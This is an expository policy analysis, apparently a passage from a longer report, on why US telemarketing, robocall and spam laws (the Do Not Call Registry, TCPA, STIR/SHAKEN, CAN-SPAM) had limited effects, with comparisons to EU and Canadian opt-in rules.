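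Some companies also switched from calls to mail. American Banker's *Telemarketers look for a new niche* reported that credit card issuers mailed nearly 1.3 billion offers in the first quarter of 2004, 8% more than a year earlier. The registry may not explain the whole increase, because Epsilon, an agency that had made sales calls for other companies, had already been leaving that business for a couple of years. This shift is probably a gain, since a letter costs the sender more than a call and doesn't interrupt the person who receives it.

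### Companies that obeyed and fraudsters who did not

The best sign that lawful businesses took the list seriously is that they obtained it. In the year to September 2004, 7,734 organizations paid for the data and another 64,168 used the free allowance of up to five area codes, according to the FTC's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2003 and 2004* (2005). Nearly 1,500 organizations that were exempt from checking the list also obtained it.

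The authorities could also find and punish companies of this kind. By the end of 2004 the FCC had sent warnings to 16 companies, nearly all of them lenders or other finance firms. AT&T, one of whose units ran the registry under contract, paid $490,000 to settle a case about its own calls. A company like that has an address, assets and a reputation to lose, and can comply just by deleting numbers from its call list.

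A fraudster already faces prison if caught, so a fine for calling a registered number adds little deterrence. He also has no reason to pay for the list. Some fraudsters made money from the registry itself. In four of the ten lawsuits the FTC had by then identified as related to the registry, it accused the defendants of deceiving people who wanted protection from sales calls, for instance by charging them to join the free list.

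Complaint figures are a poor measure of how much the registry achieved. People filed about 580,000 complaints in its first year, fewer than one for every hundred registered numbers, and the FTC took this as a sign that companies were complying. The GAO replied that people may not bother to complain. In fiscal year 2025 the FTC received 2.6 million complaints, again about one for every hundred of the 258 million registered numbers. Yet the FTC reported around five million complaints in 2021, when the same list was in force. In *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book*, the FTC warns that it does not verify complaints and that they are not a survey.

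Most of the 2025 complaints concerned robocalls rather than live telemarketing. Debt reduction schemes and callers pretending to be the government, a business or a relative were among the most common subjects. These callers use internet telephony and false numbers, and the Do Not Call list was never likely to stop them.

### What the courts changed

Telemarketers sued over the registry before it took effect, arguing that the government could not restrict sales calls while allowing charities to make equally annoying ones. Court orders delayed the registry's full operation by about a week, but a federal appeals court upheld it in *Mainstream Marketing v. FTC* (2004). The court considered the restriction narrow enough because it covered only commercial calls to people who had asked not to receive them.

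In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government from the TCPA's ban on robocalls to cell phones. Political consultants who wanted to make their own robocalls argued that this favored one kind of speech over others. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed but struck out the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Telemarketing and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)*. EPIC and the National Consumer Law Center had both asked the Court to keep the ban. The NCLC argued that without it robocalls might multiply until legitimate calls became ineffective, as they do when people stop answering their phones.

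In 2021 the Supreme Court greatly narrowed what the 1991 law covers. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, a man sued because Facebook kept texting him security alerts about an account he said he did not have. The dispute was over the words "using a random or sequential number generator" in the law's definition of an autodialer. Those words described the machines of 1991, but companies had since moved to dialing from stored lists of customers or prospects. The Court ruled unanimously that a system that only dials numbers from a list, without such a generator, is not an autodialer. Companies can therefore dial or text millions of listed cell phones without breaking the autodialer rule, although they still need consent to play a recorded or artificial voice.

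EPIC had warned that this reading would invite "easy circumvention." But under the broader reading, an ordinary person might have broken federal law by calling a friend, because every smartphone can store numbers and dial them. The House committee had noticed a similar problem in 1990, when businesses worried that its definition would cover office computers. Congress could have avoided the problem by defining the offense by the number of calls rather than by the equipment. Because the law described the technology precisely, it was easy to apply at first, but part of it became nearly useless once callers changed their methods.

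*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) was a suit over unwanted faxes. The FCC had decided that the fax ban did not cover advertisements received through an online fax service, and the lower courts considered that decision binding. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that trial judges hearing such suits must interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view only appropriate respect. The ruling let the chiropractors argue that the FCC had read the fax ban too narrowly, but it also lets callers argue that the agency has read other provisions too broadly, including in its 2024 decision that AI voices count as artificial.

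The FCC decided in 2003 that a text counts as a call under the autodialer rule. But the part of the law that lets people sue over Do Not Call violations refers to a "telephone call," and the federal appeals court in Chicago has held that this does not include texts. The court rejected "the march of technology" alone as a reason to change what a statute means (opinion on FindLaw). Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)* (2026) reported that several trial judges in the southeastern states had ruled the same way and that one of the cases was on appeal. Where these rulings stand, someone on the registry who gets repeated sales texts has to rely on the government or on some other law.

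### Do the lawsuits punish the wrong callers?

Businesses complain that the TCPA is "too strong of a hammer" for so small an injury. Their best example is the reassigned phone number. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery* (2012), a federal appeals court held that consent must come from the person who has the number now. Suppose a lender has permission to call 100,000 customers with a recorded message, but 1% of them have given up their numbers without telling it. At $500 per call, one round of calls to those numbers could cost the lender $500,000, even though it tried to call only people who had agreed. The threat is serious because one class action can cover all 1,000 wrong numbers. In a 2002 suit against Fax.com, which sent faxes for advertisers, the plaintiffs sought $2.2 trillion.

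The usual reply is that hardly anyone would sue over such small injuries without fixed damages. The court that decided *Soppet* made this point in a 2001 case under another consumer law, and compared such awards to a bounty for helping to enforce the law. EPIC concedes that class settlements often pay consumers little, but argues that they usually force companies to change how they make calls. In interviews, lawyers told Waller and colleagues that class actions had made businesses much more aware of the law and more likely to comply. This is weak evidence, because the study was funded by a TCPA class action settlement and made no comparison with a period or place without such suits. But the lawyers' claim is plausible, given how few penalties the FCC imposed.

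Even Waller and colleagues, who want to preserve the right to sue, accept that it does little to deter people who deliberately break the law and hide. A lawyer working for a share of the award gains nothing by pursuing a caller he can't identify, so he is more likely to sue a bank for calling reassigned numbers. The suits therefore give lawful companies a strong reason to be careful, but beyond a certain point the extra deterrence falls on honest mistakes. The Do Not Call provisions deal with this by protecting a company that has taken reasonable care to prevent illegal calls. The sections on robocalls and faxes have no such general defense, but the FCC adopted one for reassigned numbers in 2018. It protects a caller who checked the agency's database of reassigned numbers, which opened in 2021, if the database wrongly showed that the number had not changed hands. The lender in the example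 could therefore avoid most of the risk by checking its list against the database before each round of calls.

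## Why did robocalls return, and have rules for phone companies reduced them?

Robocalls returned because internet calling made each call almost free and let callers work from abroad and display false numbers, which is called spoofing. Since 2019 the United States has made the phone companies that carry the calls much more responsible for stopping them. The new rules have probably reduced spoofing, and they helped end the largest illegal robocall operation the FCC had ever investigated. But the total number of robocalls has hardly changed.

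### How calls became cheap again

Around 1970, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and an international call a dollar or more. Phone companies rounded every call up to a full minute. Today the wholesale price of a call to an American cell phone is less than a cent a minute from almost anywhere in the world, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

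Phone companies also began to bill in six-second units instead of rounding up to the next minute, which saves a lot of money for a caller whose calls mostly end in a hang-up. At one cent a minute, a 12-second call costs 0.2 cents instead of a full cent. The fraudster in the hypothetical example takes in half a cent per call on average, so he makes a profit, but he would lose money if companies still rounded up.

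Six-second billing created a market for small internet phone companies that specialize in short calls. They are easy to start because they don't need their own lines or equipment. Many have hardly any staff and run on rented servers, with a virtual office and online sign-up. In 2024 the people who trace illegal calls found 714 phone companies, 275 of which had never appeared in a trace before.

Spoofing, or displaying a false number, makes people more likely to answer and hides the caller from investigators. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans it when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The law allows innocent uses, such as a business displaying its main number on every outgoing call. But like the Do Not Call list, it adds little to deter fraudsters.

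### The companies that carry one illegal call

Suppose the fraudster works abroad and calls a woman in Ohio, displaying a number with her area code. He buys service from a small internet phone company in his country, the *originating* provider, which may know little more about him than his email address and how he pays. That company passes the call to a *gateway* provider, the first company in the United States to handle it. The call may then pass through one or more *intermediate* providers before it reaches the *terminating* provider, the woman's phone company. Each company may know only which company handed it the call, and the woman sees only the number the fraudster chose.

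The companies that handle a call have different incentives. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Intermediate providers have some reason to dislike robocalls, because very short calls take up capacity and bring in little money. The terminating provider has to deal with annoyed customers but knows the least about who made the call.

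Even if regulators can never reach a fraudster abroad, they can act against the phone companies that carry his calls. Those calls have to enter the country through a gateway provider with facilities in the United States, and the FCC can order other companies to stop accepting that provider's calls.

### Signed caller ID

Congress passed the TRACED Act at the end of 2019. It let the FCC fine illegal robocallers without warning them first and gave the agency four years instead of one to act against intentional violations. It also required the FCC to make phone companies adopt a system of signed caller ID called STIR/SHAKEN by June 30, 2021. The technology already existed when Congress required it, and the industry had set up a body to govern the system in 2018 (STI-GA, 2026).

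The originating provider attaches a digitally signed record to each call. The record contains the calling number, the provider's name and a letter, called an attestation, for how much the provider knows about the caller. The terminating provider checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The three letters mean roughly the following:

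- A: the provider knows its customer and knows that he has the right to use the number.
- B: the provider knows its customer, but not whether he has the right to use the number.
- C: the provider can't confirm either, usually because the call came from another company.

The gateway provider would normally give the call to Ohio a C, because the company that originated the call is abroad. The C identifies the gateway provider, which helps anyone who later tries to trace the call. It does not mean that the number is false, because calls from abroad that show their real number get a C too.

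Even a correct A doesn't show that the caller is honest. The people behind a campaign of car-warranty robocalls bought nearly 500,000 phone numbers in at least 229 area codes in two months, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC cracks down on vehicle warranty robocalls*. Callers who buy local numbers can look local without spoofing, and their providers can truthfully sign the calls with an A.

Many signatures are also wrong. In 2024 Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, relying on its customer's general assurance about the numbers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) collects other figures, mostly from vendors and trade groups that want particular rules. According to Numeracle, 48% of illegal calls carry an A. Transaction Network Services, which sells call analysis to phone companies, found that some of the largest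 carriers put an A on about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so on 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. This last figure overstates the failure, because a carrier that gives a B makes no claim about the number.

TNS also reports that 93% of signed calls between the largest carriers had an A in 2025. Most of those calls were presumably legitimate. If about half of illegal calls also have an A, then an A is only weak evidence that a call is genuine.

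The FCC thinks vague standards are partly to blame. The technical standard lets each provider decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number. When a caller buys service through a reseller, the originating provider may know only the reseller.

Signatures work only on networks that use internet technology, so a call's signature can also disappear if any company along the route still uses an older system. TNS found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers arrived signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones did. In *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* (2025), TNS warned that offenders were increasingly exploiting smaller carriers that had not finished upgrading. TNS sells protection against such calls, but its complaint is common. When the FCC asked how well signing worked, eight respondents mentioned older networks and five mentioned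 improper A's, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

### Tracing calls and cutting off providers

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies that the FCC has designated to trace calls, follows the chain backwards. It first asks the terminating provider who handed it the call. That company names the one before it, and so on until the group reaches the originating provider or a dead end. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company, as Schulzrinne complained in 2012. Since January 2024, every company has had to answer traceback requests within 24 hours.

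The group traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. YouMail, which sells a robocall-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls that year, so the group traced about one in 15 million. Tracing can still help, because a single campaign can make millions of calls and one successful trace may be enough to identify it. In 69% of the completed traces, down from 84% in 2023, the originating provider warned the caller or cut them off, though a caller who loses one provider can sign up with another.

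The FCC therefore also acts against phone companies. In 2021 it opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. A company may not accept calls directly from another company that is not in the database, so removal effectively cuts a company off from the American phone network. The FCC can also have a company's calls blocked while it is still in the database. It first notifies the company of suspicious calls and gives it a chance to investigate and stop them. If the company fails to do so, the FCC issues a preliminary finding and then a final order. Thirty days after the final order, companies that receive calls directly from that company must refuse all of them.

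Getting into the database has been easy. In July 2026 it contained over 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In December 2024 the agency ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. The ABA Banking Journal reported in 2026 that the FCC had removed 14 more companies that failed to fix their filings. Since February 2026 a false filing has carried a base fine of $10,000, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. The owner of a removed company can still try to return under another company name.

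This approach works best if a few companies carry most of the illegal calls, which may be the case. ZipDX, a phone company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, found that 45 carriers, less than half a percent of the companies in the database, accounted for 90% of the problem calls it analyzed. But the National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other phone companies kept carrying scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco even after repeated traces had identified it as the source.

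### The end of the car-warranty calls

The best evidence that blocking can work comes from the car-warranty campaign. Recorded messages offered to extend or renew the recipient's car warranty, but the callers were selling service contracts. The FCC attributed more than eight billion calls since 2018 to a network of companies in which Roy Cox and Aaron Jones were central figures. Both men were already banned for life from telemarketing after lawsuits by the FTC and Texas. The FCC calculated that the network made about 5.2 billion calls from January to March 2021 alone.

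Eight carriers that the FCC held responsible for carrying the calls did not answer its cease-and-desist letters, according to CBS News. On July 7, 2022, the agency told all American phone companies that they could refuse the network's calls, and two weeks later it ordered them to do so. Ohio's attorney general sued members of the network at about the same time. When the FCC (2023) later announced a fine, it said that its order had reduced the calls by 99%.

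The order doesn't explain the whole decline. Earlier efforts had already reduced the calls substantially by June 2022, from nearly 30 million a day, according to YouMail, as cited in The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*. YouMail measured a further fall of 80% that summer, which Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction* (2022) linked to the Ohio lawsuit. The FCC and Ohio coordinated their actions, so there is no good way to separate the effects of the blocking and the lawsuit. Two lifetime bans had failed to stop the calls, which nearly ended before anyone had paid a fine.

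The campaign was also an unusually good target, because one network made most of the calls and used a recognizable message. Its 30 million calls a day came to about 11 billion a year, but YouMail's estimates of all robocalls stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. Other robocalls must have replaced most of those that disappeared. Some of the replacements may have been legitimate reminders, so this does not prove that other fraudsters took over.

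### Fines that nobody pays

The FCC fined the car-warranty network $299,997,000, about 6 cents for each of its 5.2 billion calls. The hypothetical fraudster makes 0.3 cents a call, so a fine of that size would deter him if he thought his chance of paying it was more than about one in twenty. The network did not respond when the FCC proposed the fine, and did not pay it. In September 2023 the FCC referred the case to the Department of Justice for collection.

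Fines for robocalls usually go uncollected. Between 2018 and 2024, the FCC referred ten unpaid fines for robocalls and spoofing to the Justice Department. In 2024, neither agency collected any money for violations of the section of federal law that covers robocalls, junk faxes and spoofing. Earlier figures for the FTC were only a little better. For a robocaller who hides his money, the main penalty is probably losing access to the phone network.

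### Fewer complaints, but about as many calls

If signing works as intended, spoofing should have fallen more than robocalls in general. The complaints that people made to the FCC are consistent with this:

| Year | Robocalls and junk faxes | Do Not Call violations | Harmful spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
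| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, while those about robocalls and junk faxes fell by 14%. In 2024 spoofing complaints kept falling while the other two kinds rose. One complaint can count in several categories, and people often can't tell whether a number is false, but both problems existed throughout the period, so they don't easily explain why spoofing complaints fell so much faster. Fraudsters may have switched from false numbers to rented real ones, which would do little to help the people they call.

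The FCC (2023) counted about 193,000 complaints in 2019, 157,000 in 2020 and 119,000 in 2022. About half of that fall came before the signing deadline in June 2021, so the signing rule may not explain all of the overall decline.

There is no official count of robocalls, and the FCC cites estimates by YouMail and another vendor, Hiya. YouMail extrapolates from calls to millions of its users, according to Enterprise Security Tech. People who install a blocking app may get more unwanted calls than others, and YouMail benefits if the problem looks large. Its total also includes payment reminders and other calls that people often want.

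With those reservations, the estimates show no lasting drop after the signing deadline, the car-warranty order or the 24-hour rule for tracing. Robocalls totaled 52.5 billion in 2025, down about 1% from 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. They then averaged under 4 billion a month for half a year, the first such stretch since May 2022. But YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reported a second monthly rise. July's total of 4.35 billion was the highest in a year and about the same as in July 2025. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the July calls, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

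The rules may have helped even though the number of calls held steady, since calls remained so cheap to make that they might otherwise have multiplied. YouMail also counts attempts to reach its users, and a call that the phone company labels as spam wastes less time than one that appears to come from a neighbor. That could explain why complaints fell while the number of calls did not. Complaints may also have fallen because people stopped answering unknown numbers and no longer bother to complain. In that case, a clinic calling with a test result would still have as much trouble reaching its patient as before.

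### Texts and live calls

A fraudster whose calls no longer get through may send texts instead, since signed caller ID was designed for calls. The FCC has extended some defenses to texts. Since September 2024 it has required mobile companies to block texts that appear to come from certain numbers that should not be sending any, such as invalid or unused ones. The rule is evidence that regulators saw a problem, but not that robocallers caused it by switching, because texting is cheap enough to attract fraudsters whether or not anyone blocks their calls. Measuring how much switching occurs would require following the same offenders before and after a rule, or at least comparing texts to customers of phone companies that adopted the defenses at different times.

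The evidence of a move to live calls is slightly better. The Industry Traceback Group traced 607 live calls in 2023 and 1,408 in 2024, while its traces of robocalls fell by 131. The group chooses which calls to trace, so the increase may partly reflect its priorities, although the FCC says the group was responding to new tactics. A live call avoids the ban on recorded messages, but the fraudster has to pay someone to talk. If the rules have driven fraudsters to live calls, they have raised the cost of each attempt without stopping the fraud.

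### Knowing the customer

In April 2026 the FCC proposed to specify how originating providers must identify their customers. These providers already have to know their customers and try to keep illegal callers off their networks, but each company decides how to do this. The proposal would require them to verify a customer's information, keep it and recheck it later.

A second proposal, made in May, covers the companies from which a provider accepts calls. The provider would have to collect and check details such as a real street address and the owners' identity documents, monitor the calls, and refuse service to any company likely to be a source of illegal ones. The FCC wants to be stricter with phone companies than with retail customers because there are only about 11,000 phone companies, compared with 471 million retail phone connections. It expects the checks to raise the cost of appearing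 legitimate and the chance of exposure, which is close to what Katyal meant by cost deterrence. The proposed rules would take effect at least a year after the final version is published.

These measures would burden honest companies too. A small internet phone company would have to hand over the same documents as a suspicious one, and the FCC acknowledges that storing so much sensitive information creates its own risks. Stricter signing could also hurt some legitimate callers. Convo, which provides video relay service for deaf people, worries that its users' calls may get a C rating and that phone companies may then block them or mark them as spam.

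In July the FCC proposed to require more companies to file in its Robocall Mitigation Database, ask them for more information and screen them more thoroughly. This was its fifth major robocall proposal since late March, according to *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In September the agency asked for comments on a robocall scorecard for phone companies. A scorecard could give the companies a commercial reason to block calls, provided it does not also reward them for blocking legitimate ones.

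On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026). The vote also restricts providers that use equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, according to *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (KFBK News Radio, 2026). The FCC's aims included preventing espionage, so the effect on robocalls is not the only measure of the decision. That effect may be small, because callers who can't get numbers through these three companies can rent them from someone else or display false ones.

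## Why did the 2003 US spam law not reduce spam?

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 set rules for advertising by email, and well-known retailers mostly followed them. The people who sent most of the spam ignored the rules and were hard to find. Some critics think Congress should have made advertisers get permission first. That would probably have reduced email from ordinary companies, but the experience of Europe and Canada suggests it would not have stopped professional spammers.

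### The state laws that came first

By 2003, 36 states had passed their own spam laws, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne 2026, Issues in Science and Technology). Of these states, 22 required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware adopted opt-in rules, which required companies to get consent before sending advertising. California's rule, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, let companies email existing customers without prior consent as long as those customers could opt out.

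These laws had not visibly slowed spam. Postini, a filtering company, estimated that spam grew from about half of all email in early 2003 to three-quarters by the end of the year, though perhaps it would have grown faster without the laws. The FTC explained to Congress in 2005 that lawful advertisers would probably label their email but spammers who ignored the law would not, so a filter that looked for labels would block the lawful advertising and let the rest through.

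Online advertisers objected to following a different rule in each state. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the federal law's sponsors, agreed that a "state-by-state patchwork" made no sense for email, which crosses state borders. Coyne sees the same argument in current efforts to preempt state AI laws, and replies that companies tend to make it when state rules become costly. California's rule seems to be an example. Smith (2006), in *Spam*, a report for Congress, says the rule's approaching start date is often cited as one reason Congress finished a milder federal law before it took effect. The president of a Colorado email marketing firm said he was relieved.

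### What Congress required

The act lets a company send advertising to anyone who has not asked it to stop, on a few conditions:

- The routing information must be accurate and the subject line must not be deceptive.
- The email must identify itself as an advertisement and give the sender's postal address.
- The recipient must have a working way to opt out, and the company must stop within ten business days.

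Under the 2003 law, people had to opt out of commercial email one company at a time. The Do Not Call Registry replaced the same arrangement for phone calls that year.

Congress asked the FTC to study a Do Not Email registry, but the agency advised against one in June 2004. Spammers could have used the registry to find working addresses, even though honest companies would have removed those addresses from their lists. The phone registry carried less of this risk, because a machine can dial every number in an area code without a list. Opting out of spam was also risky, because some spammers offered it only to learn which addresses were in use, and then sent them more spam.

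The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators, but recipients can't. For many violations, the damages are up to $250 per email, with a limit of $2 million that a court can triple. A spammer who owes the full $250 per email reaches the basic limit after 8,000 emails, and sending more doesn't raise it. The act also provides prison terms of up to five years for offenses such as sending spam through someone else's computer without permission. The prison terms apply only above a certain volume, such as 100 emails in a day or 10,000 in a year. Unlike the 1991 definition of an autodialer, these thresholds don't depend on how a machine works.

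The act also preempted state laws specific to commercial email, except for their rules against falsehood and deception. California's opt-in rule therefore never took effect. General state laws on fraud, trespass and computer crime remained in force.

### Retailers and spammers

In 2005 FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers and found that all of them offered a way to opt out of marketing email and 89% honored it, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The agency had no comparable figure from before the law, and the main trade group for direct marketers had run a voluntary opt-out list since 2000, so not all of this can be credited to the law. But the law did make a voluntary practice mandatory. *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM*, by the email security company Cloudmark, also concluded that legitimate companies mostly follow the rules. This helps anyone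 who wants to stop a shop's weekly offers.

Samples of spam, by contrast, showed that few messages complied with the law. MX Logic, another filtering company, examined 10,000 spam emails a week in 2004 and found that 97% broke the law, according to InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005). Monthly compliance ranged from 0.54% in July to 7% in December. A smaller study, which the criminologist Alex Kigerl (2009) describes in *CAN SPAM Act*, found compliance of 14.3% six months after the law took effect and 5.7% two years later.

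The two sets of figures describe different senders. Email from a retailer that uses its own name and lets people unsubscribe is less likely to end up in a sample of spam. The decline from 14.3% to 5.7% could also have happened even if no one stopped complying. If the amount of lawful email in the samples had stayed the same, a little less than threefold growth in illegal spam would have been enough.

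### The before-and-after study

Kigerl's study used an archive of 2,071,965 spam emails sent between February 1998 and December 2008 to bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. He counted the messages in each month and tested whether the numbers shifted when the law took effect on January 1, 2004. He found no observable change in the amount of spam, and no significant change in the share that offered a way to unsubscribe, gave a postal address or came from computers in the United States.

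The share of messages with an accurate subject line fell from 81% to about 72%. But that decline seems to have begun in 2002, before the law passed, and the software's ratings of subject lines often differed from a human reader's.

The finding on volume is weak. Kigerl's best estimate was a fall of about 12%, but the monthly counts varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 55% to a rise of 69%. Even if the law had cut spam in half, the test might well not have detected it. Kigerl also tested for a sudden shift in January 2004, whereas any deterrent effect would probably have grown as prosecutors brought cases. And since bait addresses are never used to buy anything, they would receive little email from the retailers who were most likely to obey.

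Other figures make a large reduction unlikely, though they conflict. MessageLabs, a security company, reported that spam rose from 60% to 80% of email in the law's first year. AOL's members reported 75% less spam in 2004, which the company attributed to better filters as well as lawsuits. In December 2005 the FTC announced that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003 and gave law enforcement some of the credit. In its report to Congress, the FTC said that the amount sent had only begun to level off, and that less was reaching inboxes because of better filtering. Any leveling off did not last, since Microsoft put spam at 97% of email in 2009. Coyne gives a current estimate of nearly half, or 160 billion messages a day.

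### Do prosecutions reduce spam?

A law that changes nothing at first can still work once it is enforced. For *Deterring Spammers*, Kigerl tested this using 5,490,905 spam emails received in the United States between March 1998 and November 2013. He built 13 monthly measures of enforcement from news articles and compared them with the amount of spam. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015) reports that months with more ongoing trials and more convictions tended to precede months with less spam. Fines made no difference. More reports of spammers being detained were associated with more spam, but more total days in detention were associated with less.

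Enforcement rose and fell many times, so the result doesn't depend on a single date, as it would in a comparison of the years before and after 2004. News reports are also a sensible way to measure deterrence, since spammers can only be deterred by cases they have heard about. *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl 2014), a dissertation on the same emails, also controlled for economic and technological trends.

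But the method can't show that the prosecutions caused the declines. Suppose a surge in spam draws more attention from reporters and prosecutors, then spam falls back to its usual level on its own. The data would show trials followed by less spam even if the trials had no effect. News articles are also an uneven record of enforcement, because reporters are more likely to cover famous spammers than obscure ones.

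Even if the effect is real, it may occur because large spammers have to stop sending when they are on trial or in prison, not because other spammers are deterred. If so, the policy lesson would be to catch the biggest senders rather than publicize many cases.

Some of the associations could also be false positives. The dissertation used 17 measures of spammers' behavior and 11 of enforcement and public attention, or 187 possible pairs. If none were truly related, about nine would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. This is less of a concern for the main result on volume, because 13 measures would produce less than one false positive on average and Kigerl reported four associations. But trials, convictions and detentions often go together, so the four associations are not independent evidence.

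Kigerl suggested that brief detentions embolden spammers by making the punishment look trivial. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. If two months have the same total number of days in detention, the one with more detentions has shorter ones on average. Police may also have made more arrests that month because spam was unusually bad.

He says fines failed because spammers earn enough to pay them. A simpler explanation is that spammers often don't pay. Smith cites a report that Microsoft had won $620 million in judgments against spammers, not all of them under the CAN-SPAM Act, and had collected $500,000. At less than a tenth of a cent collected on the dollar, even an enormous fine would have been a small threat.

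Prosecutions may also have changed where spam came from. *Email spam origins* (2016), which used the same 5.5 million emails, found that more trials and media attention were associated with less spam linked to the United States, especially through American domain names. Some spammers may have registered their websites elsewhere. But all the emails had arrived in the United States, so moving abroad would not by itself explain a fall in the total amount of spam.

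The results for the most harmful spam are less encouraging. *Malicious Spam* (Kigerl, 2015) found that prosecutions had little apparent effect on fraud. More arrests and larger damages were associated with fewer links to malicious software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spammers don't care about money judgments. Overall, the studies give some reason to think that prosecuting spammers helps, but little basis for choosing the penalty.

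### A weak law, too few cases or senders nobody could find?

Coyne blames much of this on the law's design. Congress let advertisers email people without permission, gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce the rules, and denied recipients the right to sue. The opt-out system also assumed that senders would lose customers if they annoyed people, which is a poor assumption when messages are nearly free. One bulk emailer told the FTC that he could make a profit with a response rate below one in a million. The hypothetical phone fraudster, by comparison, needed one success in 25,000 calls.

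The law's lack of an opt-in rule can't explain much of the illegal spam. If 97% of spam already broke the law, making the other 3% illegal would have removed very little. An opt-in rule could still have helped prosecutors, because they would not have had to show that a message was deceptive, and Kigerl recommended one partly for this reason. But this would have helped only after someone had identified the sender.

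There was little enforcement. By December 2005 the FTC had brought 20 cases under the act, and the Justice Department, states and internet providers had brought a little over 30 more. Kigerl's later findings suggest that more cases would have been worthwhile. It is less clear whether recipients should have been able to sue. Microsoft, AOL, EarthLink and Yahoo could examine the traffic on their own networks and pay for lawyers, and in March 2004 they sued hundreds of alleged spammers. Microsoft collected almost nothing, and an ordinary recipient would probably have done worse.

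As with robocalls, private lawsuits would mostly have reached companies with a known address. Such suits could have been useful against merchants who hired spammers, since the act forbids a business to knowingly promote itself through email with false routing information. A merchant has to take payment, so he is easier to find than the spammer, and he is more likely to have money. This is probably the best argument for letting recipients sue, but courts would have had to distinguish merchants who knew what their marketers were doing from those who did not.

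Foreign senders were a smaller obstacle than they might seem. In April 2005 the security company Sophos listed the United States as the largest source of spam, with 35.7% of the total, followed by South Korea with 25%. But according to estimates the FTC collected, 60 to 80% of spam came from "zombies," computers that spammers controlled without the owners' knowledge. A message from a computer in Ohio might therefore be the work of a spammer anywhere in the world. Spammers also registered their websites under false names. Both methods helped to hide even spammers who lived within reach of American courts.

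A final explanation, that the law was never supposed to reduce spam, is only partly right. Senator John McCain promised to vote for a spam law, but on whether it would make much difference, he said, "I don't think so." MX Logic's technology chief said that the act "does not prohibit spam; it regulates it." By this standard, the retailers' behavior counts as a success. But the law also set prison terms for hijacking computers, which were not aimed at retailers, and its supporters said that it would reduce fraudulent email. It was much better at regulating retailers than at reducing fraud.

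### Permission first in the European Union

The European Union adopted an opt-in rule in July 2002, with an exception for existing customers. Member states had until October 31, 2003, to put it into their own laws, and several were late, according to the European Commission's *Unsolicited commercial communications or 'spam'* (2004).

By 2006 every EU member state had an opt-in law, yet about 32% of the world's spam came from European countries, according to EDRi's *EU Commission wants to push fight against spam*. France, Spain, Poland, Italy and Germany were among the ten largest sources. Virus Bulletin's *EU demands better spam and malware fighting* (2006) reported estimates that spam made up 54% to 85% of all email that year. The European figures show that an opt-in law was not enough to stop spam from being sent from those countries. They don't show how many spammers lived there, because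 some of the computers were surely zombies, controlled remotely by spammers who could have been elsewhere.

The Netherlands did much better than its neighbors under the same rule. Its telecommunications regulator, OPTA, had five full-time employees working on spam and had spent €570,000 on equipment. The European Commission credited OPTA's prosecutions with reducing domestic spam by 85%. This supports the view that enforcement mattered more than the choice between opt-in and opt-out.

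However, the Netherlands is only one country, and the Commission had picked it as an example of success. OPTA's *First year’s fight against spam yields positive results* said that spam from the Netherlands had diminished "in recent years," so the decline may have begun before the agency received its powers in May 2004. Dutch spammers may also have moved their operations abroad, in which case the 85% decline would overstate the benefit to Dutch inboxes.

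### Canada's stricter test

Canada's opt-in law, known as CASL, took effect in July 2014. Cloudmark (2015) found that spam sent from Canada then fell by 37%, and that Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. The company thought businesses had stopped sending a lot of marketing email that was not technically spam but lacked the consent the new law required.

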